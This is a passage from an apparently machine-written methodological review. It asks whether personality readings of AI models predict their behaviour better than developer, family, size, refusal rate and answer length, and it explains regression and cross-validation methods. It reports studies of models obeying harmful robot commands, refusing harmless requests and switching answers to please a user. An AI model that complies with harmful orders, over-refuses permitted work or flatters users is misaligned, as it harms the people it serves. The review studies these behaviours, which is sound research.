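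This gain depends on the standard multilevel model's assumption that developers' levels are unrelated to the reading, which may well be false for AI models. If a developer trains its models both to hesitate before deleting files and to describe themselves as careful, its level and its readings will both be high, and the estimated effect of the reading will include some of the developer's effect. Researchers can guard against this by adding each developer's average reading as a predictor. For a developer with one model, however, that average is just the model's own reading, so the estimate of what the reading adds within developers still rests on the same 12 models as before.

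Those 12 models also provide the only data for separating σ² from τ². If xAI has one model in the sample and it is unusually bold, the data can't show whether xAI's models are generally bold or only this one is. Partial pooling is still the better choice for most samples of this kind, but researchers should show how much the result changes under different assumptions about τ².

### Predicting models the regression has not seen

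All these R² values measure how well a regression fits the same AI models that were used to set its weights. This inflates R² more for the larger regression, which has one more weight that can fit chance patterns in the sample. In the bank's example, adding a worthless reading would raise R² from 0.40 to about 0.43 on average. Adding five worthless trait scores, the number a Big Five questionnaire gives, would raise it to about 0.54.

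The remedy is to predict models that played no part in setting the weights. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, define the resulting measure as a contest between two forecasts:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (expected squared error of the regression) / (expected squared error of the average).

This R² compares the regression's error on new cases with the error from guessing the average of the old cases. Unlike ordinary R², it can fall below zero, which happens when guessing the average would have been more accurate than using the regression. The gain from adding a reading can be negative for the same reason.

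If the 25 models were independent draws and the predictors roughly followed a bell curve, the unexplained share for new models would be about (n − 1)(n − 2) / ((n − k − 1)(n − k − 2)) times the unexplained share in the sample. By this estimate, the bank should expect an out-of-sample R² of 0.21 for the baseline and 0.24 with the caution score, so the gain shrinks from 8 points to about 3. In this example, adding a reading improves the expected prediction of new models if F is above about 2.1. This condition is stricter than the one for adjusted R² but looser than the F test.

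Researchers measure the error with cross-validation. They split the models into groups called folds, estimate the weights on all but one fold, predict the behaviour of the models in the remaining fold, and repeat until they have held out each fold once. They must also construct the reading without information from the held-out models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of benchmarks for economically useful work, combined test scores into broader factors and re-estimated those factors in every round without the held-out models. If researchers instead build a trait scale by factor analysis of all 25 models and cross-validate only the regression, the scale already contains information from the models they later hold out.

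Cross-validation estimates are themselves uncertain. *Cross-validation* (2021) shows that their margins of error are too narrow on average when calculated the obvious way, by treating each prediction error as an independent observation. Hawinkel and colleagues derive a standard error for the out-of-sample R² that accounts for this problem.

### Leaving out a whole developer

Ordinary cross-validation is a weaker test when models are related, because the regression may be fitted on data that includes GPT-5.4 and then tested on GPT-5.4 Mini. A held-out developer test removes every model from one developer, estimates the regression weights on the other developers' models, and predicts the behaviour of the removed models. With Contreras's sample, this takes 17 rounds, one per developer, predicting each model once. The researchers do this for the baseline alone and for the baseline plus the reading,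 then compare the errors.

Suppose the average squared error is 400 from always guessing the training models' average, 300 from the baseline, and 320 from the baseline plus the caution score. The out-of-sample R² is then 0.25 for the baseline and 0.20 with the caution score added. Adding the score made the predictions slightly worse, even if it raised R² within the sample.

This test excludes developer labels, because nobody can estimate a level for a developer that isn't in the training data. A multilevel model would put the new developer at the overall average. The test therefore compares the personality reading only with size, refusal rate, answer length and similar baselines, which suits a bank considering a supplier it has never used. If the bank wants to predict the next model from a supplier it already knows, it should leave out one model at a time and keep the labels. Only 12 models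 in Contreras's sample could be tested this way.

Researchers who study benchmark scores already run such tests. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) collected scores on a coding test and a science test for 34 models from 10 developers, and predicted the science score from the coding score. For the four developers with enough models to leave out, the predictions missed by 9.2 points on average, ranging from 6.5 for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic. To calculate an out-of-sample R², we would also need to know how far off guessing the average score would have been for the same developers.

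*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) directly reports R² for methods that estimate a model's missing benchmark scores from a few known ones. On most of its datasets, these methods predicted scores less well for a left-out family of models than in ordinary cross-validation. R² also varied widely between families. On one benchmark for text-embedding models, it was 0.87 for minishlab's models and 0.32 for jinaai's. Models were grouped into families by name, so retrained copies of the left-out models could stay in the training data if their names didn't reveal their family, which would make the test too easy.

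*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) held out five model families, each with 19 to 59 models. In personality research, by contrast, a developer often contributes a single model, so one lucky or unlucky prediction can determine how well the reading seems to do for that developer.

Leaving out a family can also test whether a result depends on that family. Thellmann and colleagues left out each family to see whether the translated exam's weight held up, and Contreras left out each developer to see whether any correlation changed sign. Neither study's researchers predicted results for the models they left out. A weight can stay positive in all 17 rounds even if the predictions for new developers are poor.

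### Yes/no outcomes and rates

When the criterion is a share, linear regression can predict impossible values, such as a very cautious model declining 110% of its tasks. Logistic regression avoids this by predicting the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a model declines a task, because any value of the log odds corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. The nested comparison still uses the same baseline and the same added reading.

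Each task now gives a yes or a no. If 25 models each attempt 200 tasks, the dataset has 5,000 rows but only 25 values of the caution score, and software that treats the rows as independent will find almost any reading significant. A multilevel logistic regression deals with this by giving each model its own level. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) used one with separate levels for the model, the prompt and the sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness). However, it used six trait scores to predict whether a model had been through alignment training, not how the model behaved. Alignment training is the stage that shapes a model's manners and values.

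For probabilities, log loss takes the place of squared error. If a model declines a share p of its tasks and the forecast was q, the average loss per task is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

A lower log loss means a better forecast. Suppose a held-out model declines 70% of the risky tasks. A baseline forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.693. If adding the caution score moves the forecast to 65%, the loss falls to 0.616, close to the minimum of 0.611 for a forecast of exactly 70%. A forecast of 99% would have a loss of 1.389, twice the baseline's. Because log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, a reading that improves most forecasts can still raise the average loss if it makes a few forecasts confident and wrong.

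### Ranks

Often the bank only wants to know which of two models is more careful, so it can replace each score with the model's rank among the 25. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between ranks, so one extreme model can't dominate the result. To calculate a partial Spearman correlation, researchers rank the models on the criterion, the reading and each baseline predictor. They then use regression to remove what the baseline ranks predict from the criterion and reading ranks, and correlate what is left. With a single baseline predictor and rank correlations of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, the partial correlation is again 0.14.

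The usual significance formulas are approximate for ranks in small samples, so a permutation test is safer. The researcher shuffles the part of the readings that the baseline doesn't explain among the models thousands of times, recalculating the partial correlation after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a correlation at least as strong as the real one. Shuffling the raw readings would also destroy their overlap with the baseline, which the test is supposed to hold fixed.

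To control for the developer as well, the researcher can shuffle only among models from the same developer. In Contreras's sample, 13 models are the only one from their developer, so they stay where they are. OpenAI's four models can be arranged in 24 ways, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's three in 6 ways each, and DeepSeek's two in 2 ways. Multiplying these gives 1,728 arrangements, few enough for a computer to check every one.

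## How much do developer, family, size, refusals and length already predict?

A cheap fact about a model can predict one behaviour well and another badly, so the baseline has to suit the criterion.

### Developer and family

Models from the same family tend to respond similarly to harmful orders. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in control of a simulated hospital robot and gave each one 270 harmful commands, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. An AI judge checked every response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The share of responses that broke at least one principle ranged from 6.3% to 98.1% across models.

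| Family | Developer | Average violation rate | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 13.5% | 5.9 |
| Gemini | Google | 28.0% | 8.0 |
| GPT | OpenAI | 36.9% | 21.1 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 63.4% | 18.9 |
| Gemma | Google | 64.4% | 25.3 |
| Llama | Meta | 80.7% | 11.1 |

The standard deviation shows how widely a family's models spread around its average. We can calculate from Nakao and Takemoto's test statistic that family explains 61% of the variance in the models' ranks. Random groups of the same sizes would explain about 8% on average. A caution score would have to improve on family's 61%.

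The developer's name alone would have predicted behaviour less well, because Google's Gemini models broke the principles less than half as often as its Gemma models. One difference is that Gemini is closed and Gemma is open-weight. Across the whole sample, the median violation rate was 23.7% for closed models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Families aren't uniform either, since OpenAI's average includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model with a rate of 93.3%.

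It is also unclear how far a family label applies to a model that someone else has adapted. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 models fine-tuned for medicine with the general models they came from. Seven of the medical versions had lower violation rates than the originals, so an original's rate didn't predict whether the adapted model's rate would be higher or lower.

A family that behaves well in one setting may behave badly in another. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on text prompts. Llama models from Llama 2 through Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers less than 0.12% of the time on prompts designed to elicit hate speech. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) compared five open-weight models on several kinds of harmful request, and Llama complied least there too. Yet Llama models were the most likely to obey harmful robot commands. Perhaps developers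 teach refusal mainly through ordinary conversation, which is very different from a robot's rigid command format, but none of these studies tested that. The bank therefore can't assume that a family with a good reputation in chat will be careful with customer records, and needs to know how the family has behaved on similar tasks.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal habits vary less within families than between them, even over several generations. Their formal comparison covers only a few generations each of Llama and Qwen, and the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusing harmless prompts). In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google took the top places, and the best and worst averages were 34 points apart. But with ten evaluations per model, no model differed significantly from the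 others. With scores this noisy, the effect of a personality trait would be as hard to detect as the effect of a developer.

Models from the same family also tend to answer ordinary questions similarly. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) gave 32 models from six families the same 10,000 questions from 13 public benchmarks. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each pair of models, they then averaged the distance between the two answers to each question. For 21 of the 32 models, the closest model belonged to the same family. If family made no difference, we would expect about five. The count fell to 17 when they summarised the distances differently, and to 14 with a measure that ignores which answer belongs to which question.

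Qiao and colleagues found that newer models are more similar to other families' models than older ones were. On the last of those measures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro paired with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. A family label that predicted well for 2024 models may therefore predict less well for current ones. But many of the benchmark questions have a correct answer, so some of this convergence may only mean that newer models get more of them right.

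*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no correct answer. Sixteen models from ten families read 15 fictional psychotherapy cases and each wrote 30 interpretations of every case, as a supervisor might for a trainee. The researchers measured each text's "dissent", its average distance from the other models' texts on the same case. The model's identity explained 47% of the variance in dissent, the case explained 20%, and neither explained the remaining third.

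That 47% is the upper limit for any predictor that has one value per model, such as a family name or a trait score. Family captured only part of it. Models from the same product line differed about half as much as models from different lines, but only five lines had two models to compare. Dissent also depended on which other models took part. GPT-4o was the most divergent model in 67% of runs in an earlier panel of three, but in only 20% of runs in the panel of sixteen. A personality reading that describes a model relative to others would also depend on which models were in the comparison.

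Exam scores provide enough data to separate the effect of the developer from that of training scale. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, using training compute, release period and developer as predictors. They divided R² among the predictors with a Shapley decomposition, which averages each predictor's contribution over every order in which the predictors could enter the regression. This method splits the variance that two predictors both explain between them, whereas the nested test assigns all of it to the baseline.

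Training compute explained 32% of the variance in performance across all models and 45% among those of major developers. The developer explained between 14% and 34%, depending on the sample, and 32% to 47% was specific to individual models. Even after Mertens and colleagues accounted for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its training compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. These figures only concern performance, and a developer that trains efficiently need not produce cautious or agreeable models.

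A model's family can matter much less than the reference material it is given. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models from seven families on 200 radiology questions, under six conditions that differed in the reference material supplied. Condition explained 45% of the variance in high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient, while family explained 8%. That 8% may be largely chance, since sorting the 34 models into seven random groups would explain, on average, 18% of the variance between models. The effect of condition can help a hospital decide what material to supply, but not which model to buy. A cross-model mean for each condition could predict the variation between conditions.

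### Size and release date

Size predicts behaviour less consistently than family does. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave models scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example by detaining people without charge. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). The researchers compared models of different sizes within three families, ranging from a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters to a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion. They found no systematic relation between size and endorsement, though with three or four models per family they could have detected only a strong trend. The language of the question clearly mattered. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

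Vega-Barbas and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four product lines. The smaller model's texts were more unusual in the Claude and Mistral pairs, while the larger model's were more unusual in the Gemma and DeepSeek pairs. All four differences were clearly bigger than noise. Because the direction varied, a regression that gives size a single weight would largely cancel these effects out and might wrongly suggest that size is irrelevant.

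Obedience to harmful robot commands does vary with model size. Among the 46 open-weight models in Nakao and Takemoto's sample, larger models had lower violation rates (rank correlation −0.36), as did newer ones (−0.46). In a multilevel regression that included both size and release date, with a separate intercept for each family, an increase of one standard deviation in log size was associated with a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower. The same increase in release date was associated with a rate 13 points lower. From these figures and the unexplained variance, we estimate that size and release date together explain roughly half of the variance between the models.

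When the regression included size and release date, the estimated variance between families dropped to zero. The regression covers only four families, all open-weight, because it requires known sizes. With so few families, Nakao and Takemoto call the zero only suggestive. The result is consistent with the 61% calculated earlier, which came from all 72 models and includes the large gap between closed and open-weight families.

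If this holds up, it would make the nested test much easier to run, because size and release date need only two weights in total, far fewer than a set of developer labels. Release date is also easy to look up, including for closed models, so it belongs in the baseline even when size is unknown.

Comparisons of only a few models can be misleading about the effect of size. In *Unpredictable Safety*, the largest of the five models (70 billion parameters) was the safest and the smallest (12 billion) was the least safe. But the models also differed in developer and training, so size may not have affected their safety at all.

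*Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026) reports the opposite result. On questions about children's health, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored up to 0.69 points higher on a 15-point scale than a model with 70 billion. However, the large model's average includes 24 technical failures out of 300 questions, each scored as zero. If that average was about 8 points or higher, excluding the failures would close the gap.

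### Recognising the developer from the writing

A reading based on a model's writing could predict behaviour simply because the writing identifies the developer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the same prompts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, each from a different developer. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each assistant, and it identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. When they repeated the test with four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

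Length and formatting explain little of this. Sun and colleagues tested a classifier on four open-weight models from different developers. Its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when they asked the models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. Shuffling the words within each answer made little difference, which suggests that much of the signal comes from word choice. But the classifier was still right more than 90% of the time after another model had paraphrased or translated the answers, so some of the signal must also come from content.

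McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, found that Llama models of very different sizes use nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in similar proportions, while models in the BigScience family differed markedly from one another. Training a model for chat changed these proportions even though its architecture stayed the same, so they depend at least partly on the developer's training choices.

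Model families also write about different subjects when given no topic. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 models from four families short openings such as "Actually," and let them continue. More than half of the output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models was about programming or mathematics. Llama models wrote more about literature and psychology, and DeepSeek models wrote about religion more often than the others.

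A program that infers character from word counts might label GPT-OSS analytical and Llama imaginative. The models' topic preferences were a poor guide to their ability. GPT-OSS hardly ever wrote about law, yet it wasn't necessarily worse on legal benchmarks. Kwon and Zou also left out the formatting that normally marks a user's message. With that formatting in place, the models often asked what the user wanted to discuss, so the bank might never see these preferences in everyday use.

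Suppose a judge gives every Claude model a caution score near 80 and every Grok model a score near 40 (the numbers are invented). If Claude models decline more risky tasks, the scores will correlate with that behaviour. But the small differences among the Claude scores may be noise. In that case, the scores can't help the bank choose between two Claude models, and adding them to a regression that already has developer labels would raise R² very little. This can happen even if the judge doesn't know whose text it is reading, as long as phrases typical of one developer sound careful.

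Sun and colleagues trained their classifier specifically to identify models, and didn't test whether AI judges rely on the same cues when asked about character.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for differences that go deeper than general habits of responding. They had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral a word is, and repeated each rating five times. They then split every rating into parts:

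rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise.

The word term is the part of a word's rating that the models share. The model term is a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The model × word term is a model's deviation on a particular word after accounting for the other two terms. It accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how strongly it is associated with a gender. These deviations were also consistent across scales, with a model's deviations on one scale 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own deviations on the other scales as from those of other models.

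Models differ in ways that a general response habit can't explain, but an ordinary trait score would miss most of this because averaging over many items keeps the general tendency and cancels out much of the item-by-item pattern. The study also can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of its developer, because six of the ten models are the only one tested from their developer. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict what a model does in practice.

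### When refusals pass for caution

A judge who sees a model decline a request may reasonably call the model cautious. In that case, the caution score partly counts refusals, and how useful that is depends on what refusals predict. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) uses harmless requests that look risky to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines.

Al Hasan and Biswas compared over-refusal with harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts to which a model gives an unsafe answer. The correlation across their 21 models was −0.03, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41.

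| Model | Harmless requests refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Refusal rates were a poor guide to how safely the five models answered. Airavata refused most often, yet it gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the toxic prompts. Qwen and DeepSeek refused at similar rates, but Qwen gave almost no unsafe answers, while DeepSeek gave them to nearly a third of the prompts.

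Nakao and Takemoto found a similarly weak relation in a larger sample. They rewrote each harmful robot command as a harmless one and counted how often the models refused the harmless version. Across all 72 models, the correlation between these refusals and the violation rate was −0.10.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between models' safety scores and their refusals of harmless borderline questions. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family, for example, scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless questions.

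Different definitions of safety probably explain much of this disagreement. In *SSP-Bench*, the models with high safety scores are those that refuse more harmful prompts, so both measures largely count refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas also count a harmless reply to a toxic prompt as safe, and a model can give one without refusing. That doesn't explain the result of the robot study, where the safe response to a harmful command was normally to refuse it. But the study's harmless commands were written to be clearly beneficial, and 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10% of them. Refusal rates varied little among those 44 models, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

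The bank should therefore decide exactly what it wants to predict. The refusal rate may be a strong baseline for predicting how many tasks models decline, but it could be almost useless for predicting the damage they cause. A caution score that mostly reflects refusals could be almost useless for predicting damage too.

A refusal rate may also predict behaviour within a family when it fails to do so across families. Nakao and Takemoto noticed that some recent Claude models and some older Gemini models refused unusually many harmless commands, so they analysed these two families separately. In both, the versions that refused more harmless commands tended to violate the principles less, meaning they obeyed fewer harmful commands. The correlation was −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models. The samples are tiny, and they chose the families after seeing the data. If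 the pattern is real, refusal rates would help the bank choose between two versions from the same supplier, which the developer's name can't do.

Refusal rates are fairly easy to score. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two AI judges label the same responses, the over-refusal figures hardly changed, but the judges' labels for which answers were harmful differed considerably. In a study like theirs, the harmfulness labels being predicted could be noisier than the refusal rates used to predict them.

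Refusal rates still depend on the choice of requests. In *SSP-Bench*, models declined on average 16.3% of the harmless questions about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Instructions can have an even larger effect. When Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly, the share of harmless commands that MedGemma 4B refused rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. The bank should therefore measure refusals under the standing instructions it will use in practice.

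### When length passes for character

Long answers have room for more warnings, reassurances and polite phrases. Suppose two models each include one warning per 100 words, but one usually writes 400 words and the other 100. A judge may rate the first model as more cautious because its answers contain four warnings instead of one. Refusals are usually short, so a model that often declines will look terse unless researchers measure length on requests that every model answers.

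Researchers have mostly studied the effect of length in ratings of quality. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often an AI judge prefers their answers, and a model could rank higher by writing longer ones. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction that uses regression to estimate which answer the judge would prefer if both were the same length.

Recent measurements differ on how much length bias remains. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a bias below 0.011 in all 21 AI judges it tested, roughly a tenth of the effects reported in studies from around 2023. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was longer only because of filler. Three of them favoured the longer answer, with a bias of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o had almost no preference.

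These numbers come from different measures and can't be compared directly, but they suggest that a judge can pass one test of length bias and fail another. Preferring the longer answer is also sometimes correct. When the longer answer was in fact more complete, all five judges chose it in at least 88% of cases.

A judge's bias towards longer answers may not change how models rank. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested AI judges on spoken answers and found that every judge tended to prefer the longer of two answers that people had rated as equal. Such ties made up only about 20% of the data, and the bias didn't favour particular models, so the ranking stayed nearly the same. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found a correlation of at most 0.15 between an answer's length and the judge's score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of models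 trained for the task, but they didn't score higher for it.

Length might affect a judge's ratings of warmth or caution quite differently from ratings of quality. In Contreras's results for responsiveness, length and other surface features had been hiding agreement between self-reports and judges' ratings. None of the studies of length bias tests whether a model's usual answer length predicts its later behaviour. For now, length belongs in the baseline mainly because it can distort a reading, whereas family, size and refusals have at least some record of predicting behaviour.

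The choice of judge may distort a reading more than length does. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score the same texts. Differences between the texts accounted for 34.4% of the variance in scores, and consistent differences between the judges accounted for 33.4%. A judge that always scores high does little harm if it rates every model. But researchers sometimes bar judges from rating their own developer's models, as Contreras did, so different panels rate different developers' models. Unless the researchers correct for each judge's strictness, one developer's models could look more guarded than another's only because a different panel rated them.

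## Do trait scores predict which models behave differently?

No published study appears to have added a trait score to a regression that already included a model's developer, family, size, refusal rate and answer length. Blandfort and Pawar also point out that the earlier work they discuss has no baseline that predicts a model's behaviour without querying that model. Several studies come close by comparing trait scores, or something similar, with the behaviour of 12 to 80 models. Two of them published enough figures for us to run part of the missing test.

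### What 25 models said about themselves

Some questionnaires may predict a model's behaviour badly because psychologists wrote the questions for people. Contreras therefore wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or declining borderline requests. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. In 240 items the model rated its agreement with a statement, and in the other 60 it chose between four responses to a situation. Contreras then used factor analysis, which groups items that models tend to answer alike, to reduce the 240 statements to 100 that measure five traits.

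The scores were very stable across runs, with scores from the first 15 correlating at 0.965 or more with scores from the last 15 for every trait. But they depended on how Contreras asked. The models' rankings on the statements were unrelated to their rankings on the situations, even when both concerned the same tendency (an average correlation of −0.07).

Contreras then compared the scores with the ratings that people and AI judges had given the models' everyday answers.

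| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges' ratings | Human and AI judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges agreed fairly well about how the models behave, so there were real differences to predict. The models' descriptions of themselves mostly failed to predict them. The average correlation between these descriptions and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

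Guardedness matters most to the bank, and human ratings were most reliable on this trait. Yet people rated the models with more guarded self-reports as, if anything, slightly less guarded. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored a little below average for guardedness on its self-report, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average. On the four prompts that Contreras chose to bring out guardedness, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings was more encouraging, at 0.35, but it rests on only a handful of ratings per model and could be chance.

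An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for guardedness, but this came from a scoring error. Contreras had averaged the items without reversing those that run in the opposite direction, and the faulty score correlated at −0.42 with the correct one.

Verbosity is the partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is sizeable, especially since noise in the ratings would have limited even a perfect questionnaire to about 0.56. But the interval, −0.18 to 0.70, includes zero. Self-described verbosity also correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. The items cover disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, so the score may reflect padding more than length.

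Contreras did not control for developer or size in these comparisons. The correlation for verbosity stayed between 0.20 and 0.47 when Contreras left out one developer at a time, so no single developer produced the result, but differences between the remaining developers could still have contributed to it. Contreras also found no significant difference in how models in different size classes described themselves. If size is unrelated to the scores, controlling for it would change little, but 25 models are too few to be confident that it is unrelated.

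### Why the criterion decides the verdict

The responsiveness result described earlier is the closest Contreras comes to a nested test. With answer length and other surface features controlled, the self-reports were clearly linked to the AI judges' ratings (0.67) but not to the human ratings (0.30). A researcher using only AI judges would have reported that the questionnaire works and that surface features don't explain why, whereas one using only human raters would have had no convincing evidence that it works.

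Without the controls, the difference between the two correlations (0.53 and 0.18) is barely significant (p = 0.04), and it would not be significant after correcting for testing five traits. Contreras suspects that the difference, if real, arises because training gives models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model could use that idea when it describes itself, and a judge could use it when rating another model's answers. Their agreement would then be weak evidence of what users notice.

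For verbosity, the published correlations are enough for a small nested test of whether the questionnaire score improves on answer length, the only baseline predictor. Length alone explains about 19% of the variance in the human ratings, and adding the questionnaire score explains another 12 percentage points, calculated with the formula for two predictors. That gain is large but just short of significance (F is 3.9, and the threshold is 4.3), and verbosity was picked as the best of five traits after the results were known. For the AI judges' ratings, length alone explains 76% of the variance and the questionnaire score adds only 1 point.

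Both calculations use the same questionnaire and models. The gain differs mainly because the judges rate verbosity almost entirely by length, while people also respond to something else. If the bank pays for output by the word, it should use word count as the criterion instead of either kind of rating. The questionnaire explains just over 1% of the variance in word count.

A model's self-description could also predict how careful the model sounds to an AI judge but not how many folders it deletes without asking. The bank should choose which measure to use before anyone calculates a correlation, because otherwise it could pick the one that favours the questionnaire.

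### Questionnaires against behavioural tasks

*The Personality Illusion* measured behaviour with tasks instead of ratings. Twelve models answered questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would lose it points. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model for its opinion on a moral dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with a user's opposing view and recorded whether the model switched sides. The other tasks measured social bias and honesty. The honesty tasks checked whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy and whether it stayed as confident on review.

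Research on people suggests which direction most links between traits and task behaviour should take. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only the largest Qwen model, at 82% agreement, did clearly better than chance.

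A trait score can predict behaviour without matching the human pattern. If agreeable models reliably gave in less often than others, agreeableness would predict sycophancy well but still count as a failure here. The 24% is also well above the 5% expected by chance, so the scores may carry some information. But the direction of the links varied between models, and a buyer can't use a score that means opposite things for different models.

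The researchers estimated the links separately within each model, from repeated runs with different prompts and randomness settings. This holds developer, family and size constant, because they don't change between a model's own runs. But it also means we can't tell from the 52% whether the scores can rank different models. The researchers also reported pooled results for small and large models and for the Llama and Qwen families, but they didn't use size or family as predictors or control for refusal rate or answer length.

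In a further experiment, the researchers tested the link more directly by telling models to be agreeable and then repeating the questionnaire and the sycophancy task. Questionnaire scores differed clearly from those in ordinary runs, but sycophancy differed only weakly and inconsistently. The same happened when they told models to be self-regulated and measured risk-taking. An instruction can therefore greatly change how a model describes itself while barely changing the matching behaviour.

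### What 80 models did at work

Laboratory tasks may be too artificial to reveal a model's character. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using public records of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. The study sampled 27,803 of 345,667 records, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task, including programming and research.

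An AI annotator labelled what the agent did at each step, such as planning or analysing a result, and a word-counting program measured its language. Together these gave 318 features. Zhao and colleagues kept the 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models, then used factor analysis to reduce them to six traits. The trait names can be misleading, since a "responsible" model is one that often writes words such as "we", "you" and "please".

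Models therefore differ in lasting ways when they work, and a good personality reading should detect some of these differences. Self-reported Big Five scores hardly did. Their correlations with the six behavioural traits averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. Among the pairs that should match, the strongest correlation in the expected direction was 0.12, between conscientiousness and planning. Agreeableness correlated weakly with "responsible" language (0.20 in absolute value), but in the wrong direction. According to Zhao and colleagues, people's self-reported traits correlate at about 0.30 with matching behaviour.

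This study has more models than Contreras's, so its weak results are more informative. The reported p-values imply that about 65 models had questionnaire scores. With that many, the true correlation between conscientiousness and planning could still be as high as 0.35, but probably not much higher.

The release date did far better than the questionnaire.

| Behavioural trait | Matching questionnaire trait | Variance explained by questionnaire trait | Variance explained by release date |
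|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Conscientiousness | 1% | 18% |
| Responsible | Agreeableness | 4% (wrong direction) | 46% |
| Energetic | Extraversion | less than 1% | 28% |

Newer models plan more than older ones and use less sociable and enthusiastic language. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agent work rewards a terser style. A model's developer probably predicts some of these traits too, since almost every OpenAI model scored below average on planning.

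Before comparing models, Zhao and colleagues removed the average effects of the task and of the harness, the software through which a model uses its tools. They did not control for developer, size or release date, either when they compared the traits with the questionnaire or when they found that models that plan more also succeed at more tasks (a correlation of 0.38). That correlation looks promising for readings taken from behaviour, though the plans and the successes come from the same records, and newer models may be better at both.

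### The favourable case

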